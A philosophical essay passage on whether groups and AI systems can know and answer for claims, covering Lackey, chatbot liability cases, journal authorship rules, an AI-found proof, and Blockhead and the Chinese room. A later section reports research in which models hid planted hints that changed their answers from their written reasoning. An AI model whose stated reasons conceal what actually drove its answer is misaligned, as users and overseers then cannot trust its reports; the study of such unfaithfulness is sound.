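Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that accounts of this kind separate a group's beliefs too far from those of its members. In her best-known example, the directors of a tobacco company all believe, on overwhelming evidence, that smoking is dangerous. Because so much money is at stake, they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is safe. If the official position were the company's belief, its advertisements would be sincere. But the company is plainly lying, so it does not believe what it says.

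Official positions would also give groups too much control over their evidence. If a group's evidence were only what its members had agreed to accept as evidence, the directors could agree to leave out the medical studies, and the remaining evidence might support the advertisements.

On Lackey's own account, a group believes a proposition only if a significant percentage of its operative members, roughly those whose decisions count, believe it and their grounds fit together. The group's belief is justified only if those members' beliefs are justified and it would survive full disclosure. That is, if the members pooled their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties require, the result would still support the belief. This last condition stops a group from protecting a belief by preventing its members from sharing evidence against it.

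Lackey's example is convincing about the tobacco company, which lies, but the mycologists vote honestly. In the version where everyone rejects the conclusion, she would have to say that the agency doesn't believe there are death caps in the park. Yet the agency would mark them on the map, cite the three votes as its reasons, and owe residents a correction if it was wrong. It seems best to say that the agency is answerable for a claim it doesn't believe, just as the tobacco company is answerable for its lie. If so, something can be answerable for a true claim and still not know it. The sufficiency reading of the participation criterion allows for this, as it did for Gettier's Smith. The tobacco company can still know things, and it does know that smoking is dangerous.

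Groups do all this through people. The mycologists see the gills, remember the earlier votes, understand objections and feel embarrassed by mistakes. The agency relies on their eyes and feelings, so it needs none of its own. Groups therefore give some reason to think that a knower need not itself be conscious, but no reason to think that there could be knowledge without anyone conscious involved. A chatbot may have no members to rely on. But a human being has no smaller believers inside her either, and Lackey's account of groups doesn't say what an individual needs in order to believe something. If a machine has beliefs, it presumably has them more in the way Ewa does than in the way the agency does.

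### The airline's chatbot

Lackey separates assertion from belief. On her view, a group can itself assert something through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for it, even if its members have never considered the matter. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal similarly held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, without deciding whether the chatbot had asserted anything.

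In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied in time, and was refused. The airline argued before a tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page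 against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

The airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a person. A ticket clerk can answer for what he tells passengers, yet his employer is normally liable for it. The ruling therefore establishes who has to pay, but it is very little help in deciding whether a chatbot could answer for a claim. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada offered no evidence about that.

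A German court later took a similar line when it refused to treat a medical practice's chatbot as a third party. OpenAI, however, won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had received a false statement from ChatGPT that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of the warnings that came with it, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor any loss. In both the Air Canada and OpenAI cases, the court looked at what the company had led people to rely on. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its site to give customers information about its own fares, whereas OpenAI had told users to check ChatGPT's output.

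### Why journals refuse machine authors

Academic publishers have gone further than the courts and said that a machine cannot be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) has told journals since 2023 not to list chatbots as authors, and in January 2026 it expanded its guidance on AI into a separate section. Its general criteria require every author to agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates questions about its accuracy or integrity. The medical journal BCMJ explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology* that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". ICMJE allows a group's name in the author line, but the group must identify the members who take responsibility.

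The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, also holds that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper and that, as they are not legal entities, they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. *Nature*'s policy is that language models do not "currently" meet its criteria for authorship, which carries an accountability that cannot effectively apply to them.

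COPE's point about legal entities is the weakest of these reasons. Legislatures made companies legal entities, and they could do the same for a chatbot without making it any better at answering questions. The other reason, that a chatbot cannot be responsible for accuracy, could mean that it can't find and fix errors, or that nobody can penalise it for them. Models can find and fix errors to some degree, and this ability changes from one version to the next.

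Journals publish papers by people who died before publication, and a surviving co-author can usually reply to letters to the editor in their place. In practice, a journal needs somebody who will reply, and there may be no such person for a paper whose only author is a chatbot.

BJPS (2026), the policy that the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted in October, gives a different kind of reason, that philosophy is a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" and aims more at understanding than at producing truths. It also bars referees from using AI to write their reports, so it keeps machines from assessing claims as well as from making them. The editors call the policy precautionary and expect to change it as AI changes. They think being too strict is less risky than being too permissive, which doesn't imply that a machine could never do the work.

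### A proof signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper whose author line reads "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. In a plane, a transformation may move every point and still keep the points of some line on that line. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind on a Hilbert space must keep some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, within itself, and the paper constructs a transformation that doesn't.

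*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the paper's closing note. According to the note, an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and researchers at Anthropic then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. During its search, the model had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a related question, and the paper credits that result. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not given the model's exact name. The author line names a family of models, so readers don't know which of them found the proof.

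Anthropic also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. A reader who suspects a gap can run the check herself without forming any opinion about Claude, and the result is better evidence than an author's assurance. But, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, no machine checks that the theorem in Lean is the same as the one in the paper. A person has to judge whether the differences between the two versions matter. Anthropic lists these differences in a separate document. For example, one estimate in the Lean version contains a factor of two that the paper's version lacks.

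Outsiders have begun to do this. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rerunning the proof in three independent checkers. The auditors also expanded the definitions in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, not just the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians have had counterexamples since the 1980s. They then tested the proof on a false version of the statement, made by removing the word "closed", and it failed as it should.

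Some objections can't be answered with a Lean file. It doesn't explain why the construction works, and it is no reply to a mathematician who thinks the paper gives her too little credit. Two mathematicians who worked on the same problem did answer for their claim. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer. A few days later someone found a gap that Gallardo and Cowen could not close, so they withdrew the paper and promised to make no more announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. In 2016 they published the part that was still valid, without claiming to solve the problem.

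Claude can do some of what Gallardo and Cowen did. It revised its own paper in August to make the proof clearer, according to the changelog to a post about an earlier result (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could make and keep a promise like Gallardo and Cowen's, but Claude could not have made theirs, because it doesn't decide what Anthropic announces and nothing would hold later versions of the model to its word.

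The researchers who confirmed the argument are the obvious people to answer an objection, though the author line doesn't name them. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, starts from the norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It recommends that a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated result should submit it to a journal and give talks on it. If nobody fully understands the result, the company must make sure that people come to understand it, partly by paying for that work. Under the recommendations, companies should also publish the prompts, the cost, and how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. An ordinary author would seldom report the number of failures, but without it nobody can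 tell how reliable the method is.

A human name in the author line does not guarantee that someone has understood the argument. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his own name and said that he had found it "working with Claude". The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Reading it at a page a minute, without sleep, would take almost six months. Alpöge can answer for the theorem largely by pointing to the Lean files, so he is in a similar position to someone vouching for an instrument. He can still do things that the model can't, such as withdraw the announcement.

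Mathematicians have tried to settle in advance who should sign a paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union in 2026, lists as a value of mathematics that authors take credit for results and "assume responsibility for their correctness". The Next Web reports that the declaration tells mathematicians to refuse authorship to AI systems. A critic, profbachman, replies in a piece also titled *The Leiden Declaration* that these recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. The critic has a point about correctness, since anyone can rerun a Lean proof, whoever signed the paper. But credit is harder to assign. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, points out that one person may have chosen the problem, written the prompts and selected the final argument while the system generated the text.

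The number of papers is also a problem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, and MathHelm (2026), a site where mathematicians can discuss AI-generated papers, followed in November. Any company's staff would find it difficult to answer questions about 722 papers the way Gallardo and Cowen did for one.

Outside discussion also protects groups against shared errors. Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, examines groups whose members check what outsiders tell them but accept one another's word more easily, so one member's false belief can spread to all the others. Ólafsson thinks such a group should belong to a wider community of connected groups. This advice applies to Anthropic's researchers, who were checking their own company's model. Publishing the Lean files lets other people find what they might have missed.

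### A proposal for trustworthy machines

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) propose that a machine should have to meet standards of competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour before people rely on its claims. They consider what such systems do and set aside whether the systems have justified beliefs.

To be competent in their sense, a system should score highly on factual questions, distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and be able to judge how reliable its sources are. It should also update related claims when it learns something new. For example, if it learns that there is a new pope, it should update what it says about the views of the Catholic Church.

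Marchal and colleagues call a system's claims falsifiable if they come in a form that lets other people prove them wrong. On request, the system should report what evidence and tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and what would make it give up its conclusion. This account must describe how the system actually reached its answer, which the written reasoning of current models often fails to do. Marchal and colleagues hope that research on the inner workings of networks will one day let auditors check whether such accounts are accurate, though they admit that the methods may not work on the largest models.

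The virtues they mean include truthfulness, humility about what one knows, and readiness to revise. They hold that a system that reliably behaves in these ways does the same job as an honest person, whatever its internal states. They draw no conclusion about knowledge from this, but someone who accepted the independence thesis could adopt most of their list.

They add a requirement of *provenance*, a record of where a claim came from. Each system would carry a credential that other software could verify, with details such as the system's owner, version and main training data. Signed records would show who produced a piece of content and on whose authority, and a public log could list important changes to models and retractions of false outputs. With such records, Priya could have established in her evening conversation which version of the model told her that the library closed at eight,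 and a retraction could have reached the next person who asked. However, others could use the records for surveillance. Explanations can also backfire, since people sometimes trust a system more merely because it offers one.

Provenance records will often show which company ran a model. This makes it easier to hold the company answerable for the model's claims, and may leave less reason to hold the model itself answerable. But Marchal and colleagues observe that human experts owe much of their credibility to institutions, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. A scientist in a field without journals, records or a way to publish corrections would also find it hard to answer for her claims.

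### Unable, or not allowed

Some rules exclude people who lack the relevant ability. Five-year-olds, for example, cannot sign a mortgage because they wouldn't understand it. Other rules exclude people who have the ability, as California's law on witnesses did in the 1850s. One way to tell which kind the authorship rule is would be to consider what would happen if editors dropped it.

Suppose a journal accepted Claude as the sole author of a paper. An editor could ask the model about a step in a proof and might well get a good answer. If she asked for the records behind an experiment, the model could supply them only if its operator had kept them and given it access. If she banned the author for three years, it is unclear what the ban would apply to, since the operator could submit its next paper under another model's name.

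Missing records, missing access and the lack of authority to publish a correction are defects in the arrangements around the model, and developers could remedy them. An employee also has that authority only because someone gave it to her. In these respects, nobody has yet let machines answer for their claims.

If answering for a claim requires minding penalties, no change in the rules could make a chatbot without interests answer for one. A legislature could give the chatbot a bank account, and Moffatt could have collected the C$650.88 from it instead of from the airline. But the chatbot would not mind losing the money.

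A trial would be better evidence of whether a model can answer for its work, in the sense of finding and correcting errors, than any existing rule. A company could give a model a lasting record of its published papers and let it receive objections and post corrections under its own name for a year. Outside mathematicians could judge its replies, checking whether it withdrew claims it could not defend and stood by those it could, and whether its successor repeated the mistakes.

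## Whether internal constitution can be left out

A trial of that kind would record how a model dealt with objections, but not what the hardware was made of, whether the model felt anything, or how it arrived at its replies. The independence thesis implies that these omissions don't matter, and it is easier to assess as three claims. *Independence from material* is the claim that it makes no difference whether a candidate for knowledge consists of cells or silicon. *Independence from experience* is the claim that it makes no difference whether there is anything it is like to be the candidate. *Independence from organisation* is the claim that it makes no difference how the candidate's parts work together to produce what it says. A good objection to one may not count against the other two.

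### Material

When Nadia tells a visitor that the library closes at eight, he credits her with knowing it without examining her brain. People recognised knowledge in one another long before they understood what brains do. Aristotle, for example, could tell who knew geometry even though he thought the brain cooled the blood.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, extend this practice to language models. People are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and they recognise a model's answers in the same way. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that the model answered is also justified in saying that it has them. But someone who doubts that the model has beliefs can conclude from the same premise that it didn't strictly answer, as she might say of a telephone speaking clock.

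People may also credit someone with knowledge without examining what is inside them only because they take for granted what they would find. Suppose an X-ray showed that a man's skull contained only a radio, which a woman in another town used to hear what he heard and to move his lips. His friends would conclude that she had known the things they thought he knew. A discovery about what is inside someone can therefore overturn a judgment about who has knowledge.

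But the radio's material isn't the problem. If surgeons replaced some damaged cells in Nadia's brain with electronic parts that received and sent the same signals, she would go on advising visitors for the same reasons and with the same second thoughts. If the surgeons continued until no cells were left, it is hard to see at which operation she would have stopped knowing when the library closes. Perhaps nobody could build such parts because cells do something that electronics can't, but that would give no reason to exclude an electronic part that did the job. An opponent could also say that Nadia's experiences would have faded along the way, but then material would matter only because experience did.

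### Experience

A woman in dreamless sleep still knows her own address, so knowing something doesn't require having an experience at the time. But she has experiences when she is awake, and it is less clear whether something that has never had an experience could know things.

The philosopher Ryan Simonelli argues in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) that conceptual understanding does not require feeling. On his inferentialist account, to have a concept is to have mastered a word's role in inference, and training on text could in principle be enough for that. A system might learn that tigers are animals, that a tiger in the garden is a reason to stay indoors, and that nothing can be both a tiger and a plant. If grasping "tiger" consists in mastering such connections, the system does not need feeling to grasp it.

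Many inferentialists require more than connections among sentences. Pete Wolfendale's *Computation and its Connotations*, a post on the blog Deontologistics, follows Sellars in recognising moves into language, such as looking out of the window and saying that it is raining, and moves out of it, such as hearing this and picking up an umbrella. Wolfendale still thinks inference matters most. A blind biologist may be unable to recognise a tiger on sight, but she must understand that a tiger is an animal.

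The biologist can hear and touch things, so her case doesn't show that a system could do without moves into language. Simonelli has defended a stronger position, *hyper-inferentialism*, on which relations among sentences are enough for meaning. But independence from experience doesn't require hyper-inferentialism, because on Brandom's account a machine with a camera could make moves into language without feeling anything. McDowell would deny that the machine had the reason that seeing provides.

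*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) uses the mathematics of meaning to reach a conclusion similar to Simonelli's. It argues that quantum-like structures model how both humans and machines handle meaning, and that language models have a genuine understanding that involves no experience. The shared mathematics only weakly supports this, since the same equation can describe both a pendulum and an electrical circuit.

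Sambrotta denies that current models understand anything, on the grounds that they lack the capacity to occupy any normative status, such as being committed to a claim. This argument doesn't rest on feelings either, since Sambrotta distinguishes lacking that capacity from lacking sentience. Experience could still matter to normative status, though. Butlin and Viebahn hold that listeners must be able to sanction whatever makes an assertion. If a penalty counts as a sanction only when the speaker minds it, a system without feelings could not assert anything.

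Knowledge about experience is the hardest case for Simonelli's side. Someone born without a sense of smell can know that gas companies add a chemical to gas so that people will notice leaks. He may not know what the chemical smells like, and no skill in giving reasons will give him that knowledge. A machine without experiences might be incapable of that sort of knowledge and still be a candidate for knowing when a library closes.

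### Building a reasoner from simpler abilities

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom discusses artificial intelligence without considering what a machine is made of or what it feels. He asks whether an algorithm could combine simpler abilities into the ability to take part in giving and asking for reasons. For example, a child who can multiply, subtract and follow steps in the right order can do long division without any further ability. For this approach to explain language, the simpler abilities must be ones that something without language could have. Brandom calls the view that language can be explained this way "pragmatic AI functionalism", and he thinks it fails.

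Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, sets out the argument before attacking it. A language user must be able to make assertions and to tell good inferences from bad ones. But most inferences are good only if nothing interferes. For example, a dry, well-made match will light when struck, unless it is in a strong electromagnetic field. If a metal enclosure called a Faraday cage keeps the field out, the match will light after all, but not if the room has no oxygen. In principle, any belief could matter to any inference.

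Language makes this worse, because speakers can invent new properties without limit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, including those in the floor. Someone who had to check whether each such fact affected her belief that the floor would hold her could never cross the room. She therefore needs a third ability, to ignore nearly everything she could consider. Brandom argues that only a language user can have this ability, because nobody can ignore what she could not attend to, and only language allows anyone to attend to properties like being a fridgeon. If he is right, one of the simpler abilities needed for the explanation already requires language, so the explanation is circular.

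Schaefer replies that animals face a similar problem and cope with it. For a lioness, a young animal nearby is normally a reason to pounce, but not if its large parents are standing beside it. While she stalks a zebra, she ignores the pebble next to her paw and the possibility of spinning round three times, though she would attend to spinning if a circus fed her for it. A pet dog can learn that it mustn't lie on the bed, that nobody will punish it while its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means the owner is back. If animals without language can ignore what doesn't matter, an algorithm could start from that ability.

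Brandom could answer that no dog has to ignore fridgeons, because no dog could think of them. But Schaefer needs only the plausible claim that there is no fixed limit to what a dog could learn to attend to. His reply still relies on animals having the ability to ignore things without explaining how that ability works, so an engineer would still have to build it.

Language models bear on the argument more directly than lionesses do. The computer that runs a model mostly multiplies, adds and compares numbers, which a pocket calculator can do without language. If the model really takes part in giving reasons, an algorithm has produced this capacity by combining abilities that don't require language. Models do seem able to ignore fridgeons. If someone asks whether a floor will bear a piano, a model will discuss the joists and not the fridge. So anyone who accepts Brandom's argument has to deny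 that models take part in giving reasons, and needs a reason for this other than the argument itself. A defender could say that billions of learned weights don't *explain* the capacity even if they produce it, because nobody can list the simpler abilities they combine. This is a fair complaint, but the independence thesis requires only that such a machine is possible.

### The lookup table

People also seem to ignore internal organisation when they credit one another with knowledge. One accountant adds a column of figures from the top, another looks for pairs that make ten, and both know the total. Marchettoni's argument that the complexity of neural networks doesn't disqualify them from being rational agents supports this practice. But it doesn't follow that every kind of internal organisation is compatible with knowledge.

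In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, which philosophers call "Blockhead", meant to show that something could converse sensibly without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a user types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and returns the next line. If a visitor asks when the library closes and then cites a notice with a different time, the machine returns a line withdrawing its first answer, because the programmers wrote a conversation containing that reply.

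Nobody could build it. Suppose that the conversations are 1,000 tokens long, which is roughly 750 words, and that there are 50,000 possible tokens. The number of possible strings is:

50,000^1,000 = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^(1,000 × 4.699) = 10^4,699

There are about as many possible strings of 17 tokens as there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. Most are gibberish, but even if a speaker had only ten sensible tokens to choose from at each point, there would be 10^1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens to store. A model with a trillion weights has only 10^12 numbers. Millière and Buckner accept that language models memorise some of their training data, but point out that the models can memorise only so much and that they produce text found nowhere in that data.

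We can test an account of knowledge even against a machine that nobody could build. Block seems right that Blockhead had no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence in its conversations belonged to the programmers. They considered the visitor's notice and decided what a reasonable speaker would say about it, so the machine resembles an enormous stack of letters they wrote in advance. If the table had arisen by chance, nobody would have weighed the notice against the claim.

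The way the table stores its answers is also a problem. When Nadia learns that the library closes at five, her advice about dinner, returning books and catching the bus home changes. In the table, each piece of advice is a separate entry, and no part of the table serves as a belief about when the library closes. To update it, somebody would have to rewrite every conversation in which the closing time makes a difference.

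Neural networks can differ from the table in this respect. Millière and Buckner describe one trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position on the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity corresponding to one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A single internal change had affected its predictions systematically. Later work suggests that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, so it may fall between Nadia and the table.

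Independence from organisation is therefore false if it means that any system that produces the right sentences qualifies, however it is organised. A defender can keep a weaker version by saying that a system revises claims *in the light of reasons* only if a change in one thing it accepts alters its other answers. On that reading, the table lacks the capacity, so it isn't Nadia's equal in normative epistemic agency. But having the capacity then depends partly on how a system works, even if neurons, circuits and the minutes of a committee could all meet that requirement.

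### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters to other shapes, which he passes back, and the people outside read these as excellent answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since a computer running a program does only what he does, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

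Unlike Block's example, Searle's Chinese room puts no limit on how sophisticated the program can be, so the rule book could contain the weights of a language model. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second Searle would take about 2,200 years to produce a single token. People who find it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese are probably picturing a man with a few slips of paper rather than a calculation of this length.

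The usual answer, the *systems reply*, is that Searle is only a part of what answers the questions. The whole system of man, rules and notes may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as Nadia knows the closing time although no cell in her brain does. Searle responded that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. But if somebody asked him in Chinese when the library closed, the reply might give eight o'clock and good reasons for it, while in English he would say that he had no idea. A careful scorekeeper would need separate tallies for the Chinese and English answers. This suggests that asking Searle in English would not show whether the Chinese speaker, if there is one, understands.

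Other critics changed the example. On the *robot reply*, the program would understand if it controlled a body with cameras and limbs. Searle said that the cameras would only send him more shapes to match. On the *brain simulator reply*, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle said that this copies the pattern of the activity but not the brain's power to produce understanding, and he often added that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Simulated arithmetic, however, is real arithmetic. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm or more like arithmetic.

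Searle allowed that a machine not made of cells could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, so he didn't reject independence from material outright. The *other minds reply* to his argument is that people judge one another's understanding by behaviour and should judge machines the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what people attribute to someone when they say she understands, not how they can tell that she does. The same distinction separates the participation criterion at full strength from its evidential reading.

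Critics of language models still use versions of Searle's argument. In *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it."*, Belshaw reports that Wolfendale replies to these critics by comparing a model's output to a rumour. Nobody in particular intends a rumour, but people can interpret it, question it and trace where it came from. People who have never seen a black hole can also talk meaningfully about black holes by relying on experts. Wolfendale accepts that current models have no beliefs or stable view of the world, so he is defending the claim that their words have meaning, not that they understand them. Searle could agree that the Chinese coming out of his room is meaningful and still deny that the room understands it.

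### Whether the reasons given are the reasons at work

A system as a whole may give reasons that have nothing to do with why it says what it says. Ingrid could recite the good evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, although she believes it because of a black cat. Two speakers could meet every challenge with the same good reasons, but if only one of them held the belief because of those reasons, only that one would know. Whether a belief is based on particular reasons depends on the believer's internal workings, so this *basing objection* counts against independence from organisation in real cases as well as imaginary ones.

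Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", which Millière and Buckner discuss, requires someone who draws an inference to take her premises to justify her conclusion. Other philosophers think this condition wrongly excludes animals and unconscious reasoning. The basing objection doesn't depend on this stronger condition, since the objection requires only that the belief be held because of the good reasons.

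Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are the ones at work by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning admits it. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with several kinds of hint and used a Claude Sonnet model to judge the reasoning. These are the percentages of affected answers for which two of the models acknowledged the hint:

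| Kind of hint | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Consistency | 31.0% | 16.7% |
| Metadata | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Grader | 81.3% | 96.0% |
| Unethical information | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Average | 66.6% | 65.1% |

The models' average rates of acknowledging hints ranged from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates can also vary within a model by type of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24.2% of the sycophancy hints that affected it and 96.4% of the grader hints. *Lie to Me* suggests that models acknowledge grader and unethical hints more often because these are explicit and hard to explain away. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower rates from earlier work, in which models admitted using hints in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

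All of these figures concern answers that a hint had changed, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary reasoning misleads. Failing to mention a hint can also be less serious than it looks. A student who glimpses the answer at the back of the book may then find a sound proof and come to believe the answer because of the proof. But other findings suggest that traces are not always arguments. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a trace's logical validity can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, and that training on invalid or nonsensical traces can improve a model's performance.

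### What models can report about themselves

To give the reasons it actually had, a system needs some access to its own workings. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested language models for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, added that pattern to a model's activity during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. After he added the pattern for writing in capital letters, one model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

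Lindsey counts a correct report as introspection only if it depends causally on the internal state and the model didn't work it out by reading its own output. The model must also have registered the state in some way before or while describing it, since an added pattern for "love" might just make it say "love". Even the best model detected and named the added concept in only about a fifth of trials. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials in which Lindsey added nothing. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because a model with a 3% false alarm rate would still raise none in 100 trials about one time in 20.

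*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also reports that the models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a manipulated input, so perhaps they notice only that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used a stricter design. The researchers added a concept to the model's internal activity during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the text gave no clue. Under some prompts, the answers still carried information about whether a concept had been added and which one. The researchers explain that the added activity leaves something behind, which later processing reads. They don't claim that models have a special faculty for monitoring themselves.

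When a model fails to report a concept, the information may still be present in the model. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that could see a picture sometimes said that an added concept was part of the picture. The researchers compared internal states that leaned towards "yes" with states that leaned towards "no", and pushed the model towards "yes". This brought back correct reports of the concept with one prompt, but with another the model said "yes" more often without getting better at naming the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) similarly identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and others that affect where it says the change occurred.

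*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed. In its most favourable example, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model used information not available from the records. But someone who asks a speaker how he knows is asking which of several considerations settled the question, and answering that is harder than predicting an answer or noticing a planted concept.

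People often can't say what led them to a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and explained their choice. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They gave the knit or the weave as their reason, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked for reasons. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations *confabulation*.

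Like the tests with hints, these experiments create conditions in which the subject is likely to go wrong, so comparing the percentages can't show whether people or models are more candid. The experiments do show that a speaker can misdescribe her reasons and still be a candidate for knowledge, and she may even know the thing in question. The pottery expert who wrongly thinks that she goes by the glaze still knows that the piece is Toltec, because what she actually responds to is a good guide. Likewise, a model might know its answer if it followed a reliable textbook without saying so, but it would not know it if it had followed a user's guess, however good its written reasoning looked.

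But a false account of one's reasons undermines the exchange of reasons. If a colleague proves to the pottery expert that the glaze is misleading, her belief may not change, since it never depended on the glaze. Similarly, if someone refutes a model's written reasoning, the model may produce new reasoning for the same answer. Refuting a stated reason is therefore a way to test from outside whether a person or machine bases a claim on it, since a claim based on that reason should be given up. However, a speaker who wanted to seem reasonable could sometimes pass this test by giving up the claim in words only.

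### Rules and regularities

Sambrotta raises a different objection, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein by way of Brandom, that acting in a regular way is not the same as following a rule. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, and then 1,004, 1,008. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits the rule "add two", but it also fits the rule "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". If a rule were just whatever regularity his behaviour displays, he could never make a mistake, because whatever he wrote would fit some regularity. Brandom calls the view that rules are only regularities "regularism", and rejects it. Sambrotta argues that a language model has only regularities about which words follow which, and doesn't respond to the norms of inference *as norms*.

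The same difficulty arises for human beings. Brandom tries to distinguish rules from regularities by adding sanctions, so that a practice contains a rule if people correct those who depart from it. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog essay, reports the reply that correcting people is only more behaviour. If a teacher has marked sums only up to 1,000, the marking also fits both of the pupil's rules. The essay concludes that no set of facts about what people do, or are disposed to do, settles what a norm requires. Examining the pupil's brain wouldn't help, because his neurons have also done only a finite number of things.

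If people follow rules all the same, something else must distinguish them from language models, and Sambrotta thinks it is how people learn. Adults treat a child as having taken on a commitment and as answerable for it, whereas developers adjust a model to make certain sequences of words more likely. But people also correct a model during training, and Sambrotta has to explain why this doesn't count as treating it as answerable. Like the view in *Asymmetric Communication* that chatbots keep no score, this account concerns the relations between a model and the people around it. Both may be good reasons to deny that models take part in giving reasons, but neither supports a further condition about internal constitution.

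Giving a model an explicit rule for every step wouldn't help either. Brandom also rejects the idea that following a rule means consulting it each time, since one would then need another rule for applying the first, and so on without end. Searle's man consults a rule at every step and still doesn't understand Chinese. The pupil gives a better sign that he is following a rule if, when the teacher points to 1,004, he says he should have written 1,002 and corrects the later numbers as well. He is then treating the rule as something he can get wrong.

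### Constitution as evidence

Someone who accepts the objections about the lookup table and about basing can still keep much of the participation criterion. On this fallback view, a system's constitution is evidence about whether it takes part in giving reasons, not a separate condition. A driving examiner doesn't need to know how a candidate's eyes and muscles work. But if she discovers that an instructor was steering with a second set of controls, she will change her verdict, because the candidate wasn't driving. The radio in the man's skull matters for the same reason. Being made of silicon would matter only if there were some reason to think that a silicon system can't do part of what giving and assessing reasons requires.

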